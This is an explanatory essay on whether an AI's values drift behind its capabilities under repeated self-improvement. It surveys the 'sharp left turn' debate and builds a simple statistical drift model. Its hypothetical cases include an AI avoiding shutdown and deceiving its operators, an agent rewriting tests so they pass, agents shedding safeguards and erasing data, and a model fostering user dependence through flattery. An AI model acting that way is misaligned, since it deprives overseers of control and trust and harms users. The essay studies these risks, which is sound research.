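# Do Values Keep Up with Abilities When an AI Repeatedly Improves Itself?

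## What is being claimed, and what counts as a self-improvement step?

AI systems now help build their successors. Agents based on language models rewrite their own instructions, write new tools for themselves and choose data for further training. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern common to many of these systems, in which the agent proposes an update to itself and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it.

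Researchers disagree about how such a process affects a system's values. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky (*AGI Ruin*) and Nate Soares (*A central AI alignment problem*) argued that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations far better than the values it acquired in training. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. If they are right, a system could get better at its work with each of many changes and still end up pursuing something its developers never wanted. Critics expect values to carry over at least as well as abilities do.

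### The basic terms

Suppose a coding agent, a language model with access to a folder of code, is given a description of a bug and tries to fix it. The instructions, memory and tools that make the model an agent are called its harness. The agent can also edit its own instructions, its tools and the data used to train its model further, and it keeps each edit that raises its score on coding tasks it has not seen before.

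Capability is how well a system achieves goals or completes tasks, whatever those goals are. If the agent fixes 40 of 100 bugs before an edit and 50 after it, its capability has risen, whether the code belongs to a hospital or a criminal gang.

Values are the aims and constraints that actually drive a system's choices. If an agent's instructions tell it to ask the owner before deleting a file, that rule is one of the agent's values only if the agent does ask. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) put four written safeguards against misusing other people's passwords into an agent's instructions and found that two of the models they tried, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 5.5, followed none of the four reliably. A model that answers moral questions correctly shows that it knows what people approve of, which is a capability, so Soares counts such answers as weak evidence about alignment in either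 direction.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's values match those its developers intended. If the developers wanted working programs but an agent aims only to pass tests, it may rewrite a test it cannot pass. Such an agent can be very capable and still poorly aligned.

Generalization is the extent to which what a system learned in training still holds in situations unlike those it trained on. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever works for red cars also works for blue ones. The training distribution is the range of situations a system encountered in training. For an agent trained on small Python programs, working on a large program in another language lies outside that range, and so does working with administrator rights on a company's servers for the first time.

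The second of those examples matters more for self-improvement. Yudkowsky points out that operating at a higher level of intelligence is a large shift in distribution, because it opens options that a weaker system never had. An agent that improves itself can therefore leave its training distribution without anyone giving it a new task.

### Soares's claim

On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. Item 21 ends with the sentence "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Soares's essay devoted to that sentence followed on 15 June, according to the archive of GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. MIRI's copy is dated July, and some later references use that date.

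Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities start to work well in fields far from anything in its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares thinks the AI's alignment will then prove shallow and fail to extend to those fields, and calls this the sharp left turn.

A fictional team named OpenMind illustrates the prediction. OpenMind trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, and easily gets them to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. The systems learn the right answers to moral dilemmas as readily as to any other question, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy after all. Then one system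 takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over to the new situations, but its acceptance of shutdown does not. The system begins to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

Soares's explanation is that a system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, but nothing pushes it as strongly toward the aims its developers intended.

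The OpenMind story illustrates Soares's prediction but is not evidence for it. The essay's only real case is human evolution. Soares concedes that most of the evidence that could serve as advance warning is already available, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A series of self-improvement steps is easier to study than a single leap, because researchers can examine each version's abilities and behaviour before the next version replaces it.

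Soares did not mainly have such a series in mind. He distinguishes the "sharp left turn" from recursive self-improvement, the old idea of an AI that makes itself better at making itself better, and treats self-improvement as one way the turn could happen. Humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them, so an AI could presumably become dangerous without redesigning itself. In a companion piece, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger allow that the first general AI might be too complicated to improve itself before it can do great harm. They still see a decent chance that self-improvement plays an important early part, and expect a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and align.

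A follow-up essay from July 2022 comes closer to the case of repeated change. In it, Soares answers the objection that every training update could make a system both a little more capable and a little better aligned. He replies that much of the gain in ability will come from outside training, just as much of what humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An AI could gain a great deal of ability this way without becoming any better aligned. An agent that writes itself better instructions and tools is also gaining ability from outside training.

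### Which parts of the claim does repeated change need?

Soares's prediction combines several claims that could be true or false separately. In August 2022 four researchers, Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, took it apart. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.)

The first claim is that abilities generalize far, so that an AI performs well in many domains nobody trained or tuned it for. Two optional additions make this more alarming: abilities in all domains generalize at the same time, and they do so in a sudden jump. The second claim is that alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition, because the new system's abilities come from something new or because it has reached a qualitatively higher level. The third claim is that humans cannot intervene,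 either because the change is too fast for them to notice or because they notice but cannot repair the system's alignment in time.

Values can fall behind abilities over a chain of self-improvement steps without any sudden change, and without abilities rising together in every domain. Abilities do have to carry over to some extent, because an edit that helps only on the tasks used to judge it gives the next round nothing to build on. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of removing a particular constraint, independently of the other steps, and nothing ever restores it. The probability that the constraint survives 100 steps is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent, even though no single step looked alarming. Such a change is usually called value drift when it accumulates over successive steps without anyone intending it.

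The claim about alignment methods can also be weaker. In Soares's version, the methods break down at a threshold. For values to drift, it is enough that nothing holds them in place while abilities increase. Similarly, according to a later note on the post by Vika and colleagues, the wider threat model for AI risk in general probably needs alignment methods to fail in some way, but not to be fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems.

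The claim about human intervention, however, is harder to defend when change is gradual, because many small steps give people many chances to inspect the system and return to an earlier version if they dislike what they find. Whether they use those chances depends on what happens inside each step.

### One self-improvement step

A self-improvement step is one lasting change, proposed by an AI, to an AI's weights, memory, tools, instructions or training procedure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages and illustrates them with a coding agent much like the one above.

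In the diagnosis stage, the agent reviews records of its past work and finds that it keeps submitting repairs without testing them. In the proposal stage, it drafts a new line for its instructions, telling it to run the tests before submitting. The evaluation stage tries the new line on held-out coding tasks. If the result passes, the last stage installs the line, and the updated agent is the successor. The successor works differently, so it also collects different experience, which feeds the next diagnosis. If the proposal fails, the old version stays in use. A reminder that applies to only one submission is not a self-improvement step, because no successor inherits it.

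Steps differ in how deep they go. The agent might leave its instructions alone and change the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, for instance to include more corrected mistakes. This alters the model itself, and alters it again at each later training run. Or the agent might change the procedure by which it revises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Pu and colleagues keep the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that make this last kind of change and then reuse the result. They write *h* for the agent's way of doing its tasks, *B* for the choices that govern how it learns, *U* for the procedure that revises those choices and *F* for feedback. With a prime marking the next round's version, their condition is

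(*B*′, *U*′) = *U*(*B*, *h*′, *F*′),

so that *U* produces its own replacement along with the new learning choices. In ordinary machine learning, and in most methods that tune themselves automatically, *U* stays fixed. The coding agent that edits its instructions, tools and training data falls short of the strict definition unless it also revises *U*. Its edits still count as self-improvement steps, and its values can drift whether it meets the strict definition or not.

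A real system comes close to this agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and let it rewrite its own code for 80 rounds. The share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a standard test built on bugs in real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In one change, the agent rebuilt its editing tool to show chosen lines and replace a single passage, where the original could only show or overwrite a whole file. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the system changed only its harness.

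### Three acceptance rules

The acceptance rule is the test for whether to keep a proposed change. The current version of the agent is *p*, the candidate is *q*, and the score on a set of tasks is *s*.

Under a proof rule, the system accepts *q* only after proving that the change is useful according to the goals of *p*. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, works this way. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, and use benchmark results instead.

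Capability-only acceptance depends only on task performance. In its simplest form, which the coding agent uses, it accepts *q* whenever *s*(*q*) > *s*(*p*). The Darwin Gödel Machine instead archives every version that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, and then favours high scorers when choosing which version to modify next. Neither procedure tests values. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

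The score is also only a stand-in for what the developers care about. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score while the true score falls. Using unseen tasks guards against one form of this problem, in which the agent has merely memorized the answers. It also provides a small test at every step of whether the coding agent's abilities generalize, but no step tests whether its values do.

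Under such a rule, a constraint can be lost for two different reasons. The first is selection, where removing the constraint raises the score and nothing in the rule favors keeping it. For example, asking the owner before deleting a file takes time, so an edit that removes the instruction to ask may raise the score, and the rule then accepts it. The effect can be large. In a simulated computer-operations service built by So and colleagues, an agent with three steps per task solved 30 percent of ordinary tasks with four safeguards in its instructions, and all of them with none. The second reason is poor generalization. In a different run, the instruction might survive word for word while the agent builds itself a tool that erases whole databases, and the agent, which learned to ask about files, might not ask about databases. Someone who saw only the erased data could not tell which of the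 two had happened, yet the remedies differ. Adding values to the acceptance rule directly addresses selection, but it helps with poor generalization only to the extent that the test covers the new situations.

A rule that tests both capability and values accepts *q* if its score rises and its behavior passes a check. So and colleagues tried several versions of this rule. Their agent keeps notes of login details, and in some tasks the notes contain a trap, another user's working password that the task never requires. One version rejects any candidate that misuses the password in a sampled task where its parent did not. A stricter version adds 120 runs on tasks with such traps, and requires that the candidate cause harm in no more than 5 percent of them and cause no harm that its parent avoided. Both versions judge the candidate by its behavior in traps that the designers thought to set.

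## Why might abilities carry over to new situations when values do not?

Developers have to rely on generalization in situations they can't test, and Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the most dangerous situations will always lie outside what they can train on. They have to teach a system good values while it is still too weak to do serious harm. They also need training tasks that can be repeated many times, and nobody could tolerate a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology. What the system learns in training therefore has to hold in very different situations.

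That applies to abilities as much as to values, so anyone who expects values to fall behind has to explain why abilities would not. People who hold this view have offered four main explanations. Each depends on a different premise, so a finding that undermines one may not affect the others.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

None of the four depends on an AI misunderstanding people. The blogger dynomight divides alignment into three problems: making an AI know what we want, making it want to do what we want, and making it succeed at what it tries to do. An AI could know what we want and succeed at what it tries to do, yet have no reason to be nice, just as a good con artist understands the victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfill them.

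What people approve and disapprove of is a fact about the world, and a model must learn many such facts to predict human writing well. Soares uses animals to illustrate the difference between understanding a goal and sharing it. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think a chimpanzee made much more intelligent would be more likely than a similarly enhanced squirrel to remove its own hunger once it understood why hunger evolved. Soares therefore expects AI systems to do increasingly well on alignment tests before any sharp left turn, and expects the results to falsely reassure people.

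In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from caring about them, and both from reporting them to people. Developers might want a procedure that reports, in a form people can read, how good or bad any outcome would be. An AI that understood human values might not provide one, since it could lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to providing it, with judgment approaching an average person's, and that researchers at MIRI had expected this to be much harder. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged. On this reading, developers have become better at stating what goals a system should have, but they still have to make it pursue them.

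As an AI repeatedly improves itself, its abilities can get better while its values get worse. The tenth version of a coding agent might predict its owner's objections more accurately than the first version did, but consult the owner less.

### Many tasks teach the same way of thinking

Soares describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well". A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same spot at the bottom. Similarly, Soares expects an AI that learns from many different tasks to end up with much the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, whichever tasks it learns from. For example, checking one's assumptions and noticing when a guess has failed help both with finding a bug in a payroll program and with working out why a database is slow. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple laws cover every case of pooling bags of apples and dividing them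 up, and a learner who has grasped those laws can apply them to bricks without new lessons.

The well has a free parameter, in Soares's phrase, and that parameter is what the AI is trying to achieve. The textbook formula for rational choice shows what this means. An agent picks the action *a* that gives the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U*(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. Almost any experience can improve *P*, because every observation carries some information about how the world works. The same experience leaves *U* open. An agent that has become excellent at estimating *P* can plan the cure of a disease or the spread of one.

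Yudkowsky similarly argues that questions about the environment have close to a single answer, while many different goals are stable, meaning that a system holding one of them would still endorse it after thinking it over. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence has a relatively simple core that a learning process can find by chance, and that alignment has no such core.

Yudkowsky often uses a task, which Soares repeats, to separate an AI's ability from whether developers can direct it and whether it stops. The AI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes enormous ability. If the AI uses that ability to copy a strawberry rather than do something else, its developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it either accepts limits or shares a subtle human idea of what doing nothing means. Many kinds of training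 push toward the ability, but the developers have to supply the direction and the stopping themselves.

Even if greater ability does not determine an AI's values, those values could stay where the developers set them. To argue that they will break, Soares needs the further claim that greater ability works against some constraints. An agent will usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running, whatever the goal is, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with its planning, and the conflict sharpens as the planning improves. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept correction with teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold among the problems the system trained on, but a system that really understands addition will probably drop it on problems far outside them.

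This part of the argument covers fewer values than the rest because it applies only to constraints that interfere with an agent's tasks, such as accepting shutdown or waiting for permission. It gives no reason to expect an agent to lose preferences that don't interfere with its tasks.

The argument assumes that general ability has a common core and that a system can acquire this core without acquiring any particular aims. If ability were instead a large collection of separate skills, it would not carry over so far. And if systems normally learned skills and aims together, as critics suggest they do from human writing, the parameter would be less free than the formula implies. Soares says the prediction could change if we gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds and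 hopes to recognize them on sight, so nobody else can easily tell whether AI has already passed them.

### Mistaken beliefs cause trouble and mistaken values may not

Yudkowsky's central argument begins with the claim that when an AI has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". If a language model predicts one word and the text contains another, its measured error rises, and gradient descent corrects the model by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the error. A bad method of forming beliefs also leads to bad predictions, so training corrects the method along with the belief, without anyone having to foresee the particular mistake.

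An agent can have the wrong values without running into an error that reveals them. Suppose all tests of a coding agent's caution involve deleting files. One agent wants to ask before deleting files, and another wants to ask before destroying anything the owner cannot get back. They behave identically on every test, so they earn the same score. When a later task involves a database, the agent that cares only about files erases it without asking and sees no sign of a mistake in the result. If it had falsely believed that the delete command keeps a backup, it would have found out the first time it needed the backup.

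Developers can reply that they supply the missing feedback by rating the system's behavior in as many cases as they like, so that training corrects bad actions in the same way as bad predictions. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, because it concerns systems that behave well in the tested cases but fail in a wider range of cases. He also doubts the quality of the ratings within the tested cases. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn those errors too. A system can also earn a high rating by deceiving the raters. Finally, ratings act on a system's behavior, and Yudkowsky knows of no general method for giving a system a particular aim or verifying that it has that aim.

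The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, also regards testing as the central challenge, because developers cannot check directly and safely whether they got an AI's motivations right. A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence of good motives than it seems. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against treating an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time as 95 percent nice. Many different motives could produce that record, and most would not lead to a good outcome for people once the AI had more power.

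Carlsmith draws a less gloomy conclusion from the same uncertainty in another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, such as on pictures altered to fool them, but they may still be reliable enough for their purpose. If today's AI systems behave as well as they do because of a mix of strange drives, Carlsmith finds it plausible that more powerful systems with equally strange drives could behave as well or better. The good behavior would need to carry over to enough new situations, and it might do so even if the motives behind it are odd.

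The feedback argument depends on human feedback being scarcer and easier to game than feedback from physics or logic. How much scarcer it is depends partly on what counts as feedback. A commenter on Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more?* (2022) proposed counting whatever a person eventually looks at to notice problems or judge how well the AI is doing. By that definition, an agent's values keep receiving feedback after training for as long as somebody looks and can understand what they see. For example, the owner of the erased database would certainly notice the loss. Better tools for inspecting AI systems and mistakes that are visible and reversible would both weaken the argument. It is strongest when the first serious mistake removes the people who would have corrected it.

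### A flawed training environment still teaches ability

In August 2026 Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, published *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. Bushnaq wrote it at Goodfire AI, a company that does such research, but posted it from a personal account whose profile describes the opinions as Bushnaq's own. Bushnaq does not claim that the ideas are original. He accepts that neural networks favor simple solutions and that this helps abilities generalize, but argues that it helps values much less.

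Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model is doing. According to Bushnaq, the environment that produces this number is almost never what its designers imagine. Some labels are wrong, the software has bugs, and the model finds strategies that nobody considered. Training still improves the model's general ability despite these flaws, because general ability lowers almost any loss. If engineers intend to train a model on weather records and load the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will know more than it did before. If a video game is much harder to control than they intended, because the model can send only one tiny piece of an instruction per frame, the model may learn the game slowly and still get better at keeping track of a long task. Even cheating a good checking program takes cleverness and persistence.

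Good values do not have this advantage, and may even count against a model. Bushnaq imagines an AI with something like human empathy that trains on mathematics and programming. It might spend some effort wondering whether the exercises help anyone, or whether its supervisors think well of it. An AI with a stranger objective, more compatible with working through ten million calculus problems in a row, would reach a slightly lower loss, so training would favor that objective. Human raters may similarly reward agreeableness over sincerity. In general, an AI that sincerely wanted what its developers wrote down would pass up some opportunities to lower the loss, and training would favor one that took them all.

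Despite the post's title, this is mostly an argument about selection. The empathetic AI loses on the training tasks, before anyone asks it to do something new. Bushnaq suggests that graders might not even recognize a truly aligned system, since it would sometimes refuse to tell them what they wanted to hear. Better generalization would not help in that case, because the values that generalized would already be wrong.

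Bushnaq's examples of aligned values losing out are hypothetical, and the argument depends on how much such values worsen an AI's performance in training. A conscientious person can work through a dull set of exercises without asking what they are for, and an aligned AI might do the same because it judged the work worthwhile. If so, its values would hurt its performance little or not at all, and training would create no pressure to remove or preserve them. Bushnaq expects the problem to grow as training relies more on long tasks that leave models free to do unexpected things, because engineers will find it harder to guess which behavior a given objective would produce and what loss that behavior would receive.

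As one response, *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding training on decisions about escaping human control, about governing the world if an AI ever got the chance, and about how an AI should regard itself and its goals. These decisions would come up in varied contexts. If a wide enough range of cases made ethical judgment generalize as it does in some humans, Bushnaq's contrast would be much weaker. The paper also cautions that the new training has to be consistent with the training for ability, and that it could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

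### Which mistakes would a system repair by itself?

Bushnaq's other main argument concerns what happens to the errors that remain when training ends. Suppose most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data happened to have answers beginning with the digit 2. The model would learn a proper method for calculating logarithms, since it had to get the other digits right, but it would also learn a strong habit of putting a 2 first.

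This model might write that the natural logarithm of 50 is 2.912, when it is about 3.912. The error causes problems as soon as the model uses the number. Reversing the calculation, for example, gives about 18 instead of 50. In Bushnaq's version, a program that depends on the result fails to compile or poorly simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The model traces the problem to the logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring its first instinct. No trainer has to step in, and the model needs no special concern for logarithms, only the goal of making the bridge simulation work.

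Suppose that developers train a model to be nice, using ratings from people who sometimes give higher marks for flattery. The model comes to value doing things that seem nice and, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. As with the logarithms, it has learned something the developers wanted along with something they did not. Later the model observes its own behavior and notices that it likes making people dependent on it.

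Bushnaq does not expect the model to remove its taste for flattery by default, because the taste doesn't cause failures like a crashed program or a collapsed bridge. The model can judge this desire only by its other desires, so the outcome depends on what those are. It might decide that it dislikes flattering people and stop. It might just as easily decide that it dislikes being nice, or combine the two into a new trait that neither the developers nor the raters had in mind. In each case the model moves toward values it endorses, but nothing pulls those values toward the ones its developers intended.

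The developers could try to make the model want to have the values they intended. Bushnaq agrees that such a desire would help, but it is itself a value, so the developers would have to instil it accurately enough, and make it strong enough, to govern the model's other values.

The contrast between the two examples is not absolute. Bushnaq says that a system repairs its abilities only if their flaws leave it able to think clearly enough to see what is going wrong. Some false beliefs also cause no trouble for a long time, so a model that makes forecasts for the year 2060 could keep a bad rule for decades. And facts about the world can give a system reason to change some of its values. If the model's concern for its users were stronger than its taste for dependence, evidence that dependent users become unhappy would lead it to correct that taste, much as it corrected the faulty logarithm. The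 argument therefore assumes that a system's good values start out too weak or too distorted to correct its bad ones, which opponents can dispute. Whether a system repairs the values of its successors would also depend on whether that assumption holds.

Even if Bushnaq is right, an error that nobody repairs does not have to get worse. A preference for dependence could persist through a hundred versions of a model without growing. For a small error to become a large one, something else has to change, most likely the range of things the system can do.

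### Systems that create their own new situations

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, explains how that range can expand without outside help. If a group of mathematicians spends a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. Byrnes attributes this to people generating ideas, selecting the ones that work or make sense, and accumulating them, so that each new idea builds on earlier successes. The self-improving coding agent works in a similar way, using its benchmark to select what works.

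Selection needs some way of telling good ideas from bad ones. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had a perfect check when it learned chess, because the rules determine who has won. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean determines whether a proof is valid. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such check, and Byrnes thinks people make progress there largely through "discernment", a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment can improve with practice. Byrnes judged in early 2025 that no publicly available AI combined all three ingredients to any significant degree. He also remarked that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but AI systems have since proved several.

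New knowledge creates new options. People invented ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, then had to make choices about them using tastes that had developed long before. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the system's own work takes it outside its training distribution. Abilities carry over because the method that produced them works in any orderly world. The same scientific method worked for physics in the seventeenth century and biotechnology in the twenty-first. Values have no comparable method, since no experiment shows whether an outcome is good.

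A harmless error in a model's values could become serious as its abilities grow. A model that tends to encourage users to depend on it might only flatter them a little if all it can do is answer questions. If later versions keep that tendency and learn to build software, one of them might design a companion app that contacts lonely users every evening, which would encourage dependence far more effectively.

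This can happen without any change to the system's basic learning machinery. Byrnes points out that people today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. Most of the difference in what they can do comes from accumulated knowledge. An AI with frozen weights could likewise move far from its training distribution if it keeps adding to its notes, tools and instructions.

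Byrnes thinks testing a system before release gives limited protection against this, because a system that keeps making discoveries will face choices that nobody could have included in the test. An AI that runs a company, for example, is useful only if it can work out things its makers did not know. Supervision while the system is running is more promising. If people understood every new option as it appeared and told the system what they thought, its values would not have to extend far beyond the cases they had considered. Byrnes notes that this is roughly how people use language models today, but does not expect it to last once AI systems can do all three parts of the work alone.

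A system's good motives might also persist. Critics of Soares and Yudkowsky expect that an AI that robustly wanted to be helpful would bring that wish to each new option. Byrnes doubts that developers can count on this. They would want the system to look for new ways of solving the problem in front of it, but not for new ways of satisfying its own drives. Soares argues that these are hard to separate, because inventive thinking requires a mind to examine its own thinking, which may lead it to see its aims differently. Byrnes is not sure whether to accept this, and thinks that until someone knows how such a system would learn, the outcome should not be assumed to be either fine by default or doomed.

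## What should happen to values if every change is accepted for raising ability?

The explanations so far mostly concern a single system that meets new situations. When a system changes repeatedly, the rule for accepting changes also matters. A small model shows what happens over many steps when changes are accepted only for raising ability. Its parameters are assumptions, so it illustrates how the quantities depend on each other but doesn't predict how far any real agent will drift.

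### A hundred accepted changes

In the model, each proposed change shifts the agent's ability by *x* and its alignment in untested situations by *y*. Both amounts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, so a proposal is as likely to help as to harm. Their correlation is *r*, which lies between −1 and 1. If *r* is positive, changes that raise ability tend to improve alignment too, and if it is negative, they tend to damage it. The rule keeps every change with a positive *x* and discards the rest.

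With SD standing for standard deviation, the alignment shift splits into a part that moves with ability and a part that does not:

*y* = *r* × (SD(*y*) / SD(*x*)) × *x* + noise.

The noise has nothing to do with *x*, so it averages zero among the accepted changes as well. Those changes make up the positive half of the bell curve, where the average *x* is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times SD(*x*). The expected alignment shift per accepted step is therefore

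0.8 × *r* × SD(*y*).

Suppose *r* is −0.2, and take SD(*y*) as the unit. Each accepted step then lowers alignment by 0.16 units on average. A single change typically moves alignment by about 1 unit in either direction, so inspecting one step wouldn't reveal the downward trend. Over 100 accepted steps, alignment falls by about 16 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Roughly 95 in 100 such agents end up less aligned than they started.

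If *r* is zero, the average shift is zero but the spread is still 10. Half of the agents end up better aligned and half worse, and about one in six loses more than 10 units.

Directed drift, the part that comes from the correlation, grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random drift grows with the square root of that number. With *r* at −0.2 the two are equal after about 39 steps, and with *r* at −0.05 after about 630. Going from 100 steps to 400 quadruples the directed part and doubles the random part, so a correlation too weak to notice in a short chain can cause most of the drift in a long one.

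A stricter rule increases the expected alignment shift at each step. If the rule keeps only the best tenth of proposals, the factor of 0.8 becomes about 1.75. But the ability gained per step grows in the same proportion, so the expected alignment shift for a given gain in ability stays the same. Random drift is smaller because the agent needs fewer steps to reach that gain.

### Many dimensions and a pull back toward the target

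The model so far treats alignment as a single scale on which more is always better. An agent's values include how honest it is, how it handles other people's data and how readily it accepts shutdown, and its developers intended a particular combination. Any departure from that combination is an error, so the effects of random drift no longer average to zero. If each change independently shifts each of *d* dimensions by about 1 unit in a random direction, the typical distance from the intended combination after *n* steps is the square root of *d* × *n*. After 100 steps, that distance is 10 units with one dimension and about 32 with ten.

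Extra dimensions also make it unlikely that an agent will return to the target by chance. After 100 random steps, an agent with one dimension has a 38 percent chance of being within 5 units of the target. With three dimensions the chance is about 3 percent, and with ten it is about one in four million.

Biologists know a related effect, in which selection keeps pulling a population toward the best combination of traits while random mutation scatters it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a formula for this. If a typical mutation in each trait is a tenth as wide as the peak of good combinations, mutation lowers the population's growth per generation by about 5 percent when one trait matters, 39 percent when ten do and more than 99 percent when a hundred do. Harris does not think random, reversible mutation describes AI systems that design their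 successors, but the way the loss grows with the number of traits suggests that keeping many values right at once is hard even when selection acts on all of them.

Something might also pull values back. If each step undoes a fraction *k* of the existing error before the new change adds its own shift, drift stops where the correction balances the shift. With *k* at 0.1 and a shift of −0.16 per step, alignment settles around −0.16 / 0.1 = −1.6 and gets halfway there in about seven steps. The table gives the average alignment and its spread after 100 accepted steps.

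| Correlation *r* | Correction *k* | Average alignment | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +16 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −16 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 0.01 | −10 | 6.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 2.3 |

Even a correction of 1 percent per step eventually stops the drift, but only at −16.

A pull of this kind helps only if it is toward the intended values. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One of their learners moves a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever its environment last rewarded, which has the same form as *k*. They train it among people who reward only following the rule, then put it in a sandbox where an automatic scorer rewards only completing the task. When the fraction is 0.1, most copies of the agent break the rule after seven exposures to the sandbox, however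 long the earlier training lasted.

An agent that gives all its past experience equal weight keeps following the rule for much longer. After 1,000 exposures in which people rewarded the rule, half of its copies break it only after another 1,000 exposures in the sandbox. But an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen copy after each sandbox exposure will more likely than not have seen a violation after 37. By the same formula, an evaluator who checks 100 copies each time will probably have seen one after 4.

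### What the two sides expect

Defenders of Soares's claim expect *k* to be near zero and *r* to be zero or negative. In their view, *k* is small because objectives have no attractor, and *r* may be negative because better planning conflicts with constraints such as accepting shutdown. Critics expect *k* to be positive and *r* to be zero or positive.

Some combinations of the two parameters support neither side. If *r* is negative and *k* is substantial, values slip a little and then stop changing. Whether a lasting error of −1.6 matters depends on which values it affects and what the agent can do.

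Constraints that lower performance are the clearest reason to expect a negative *r*. For example, an agent might propose 200 changes. Twenty of them remove a safeguard that lowers performance, such as asking the owner before deleting a file, so each raises the score and lowers alignment. Twenty others add such a safeguard, which lowers the score and raises alignment. The remaining 160 have side effects on alignment that are unrelated to the score. If all the effects are the same size, the correlation is −0.2. The rule accepts all 20 removals and none of the 20 additions.

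Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar pressure among competing AI systems. In their model, an aligned system spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. Aligned systems may help human society thrive, but if every system benefits equally from that, the aligned ones lose ground because only they give up resources to serve people. They can keep up if people reward alignment specifically, for instance by restoring helpful systems first after a shared failure. If people can't tell the two kinds apart accurately enough, selection favors no alignment at all. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment established by restricting which systems people deploy gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it. A targeted reward adds *y* to the acceptance rule, so the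 rule no longer depends on capability alone.

Many values reduce an agent's ability little or not at all. An agent's politeness has no obvious effect on whether its code passes tests, so *r* may be close to zero for it. Reporting its own mistakes honestly may even help an agent diagnose problems and make better edits, which would make *r* positive. A single *r* for all of an agent's values is therefore a simplification, and it is better to apply the model to one constraint at a time.

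### Correlated response in animals and bacteria

Animal breeders have dealt with the same arithmetic for a long time. Selection on one trait also changes others that tend to be inherited with it, and geneticists call this a correlated response. Reeve, in *Predicting long-term response to selection*, states the general equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δ*z* = *Gβ*.

Here Δ*z* lists the changes in the average of each trait, *G* contains the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and *β* measures how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. If selection acts only on ability, the change in average alignment is the covariance of ability and alignment times the selection on ability. In the model, the covariance is *r* × SD(*x*) × SD(*y*) and the selection is 0.8 / SD(*x*), so the product is again 0.8 × *r* × SD(*y*).

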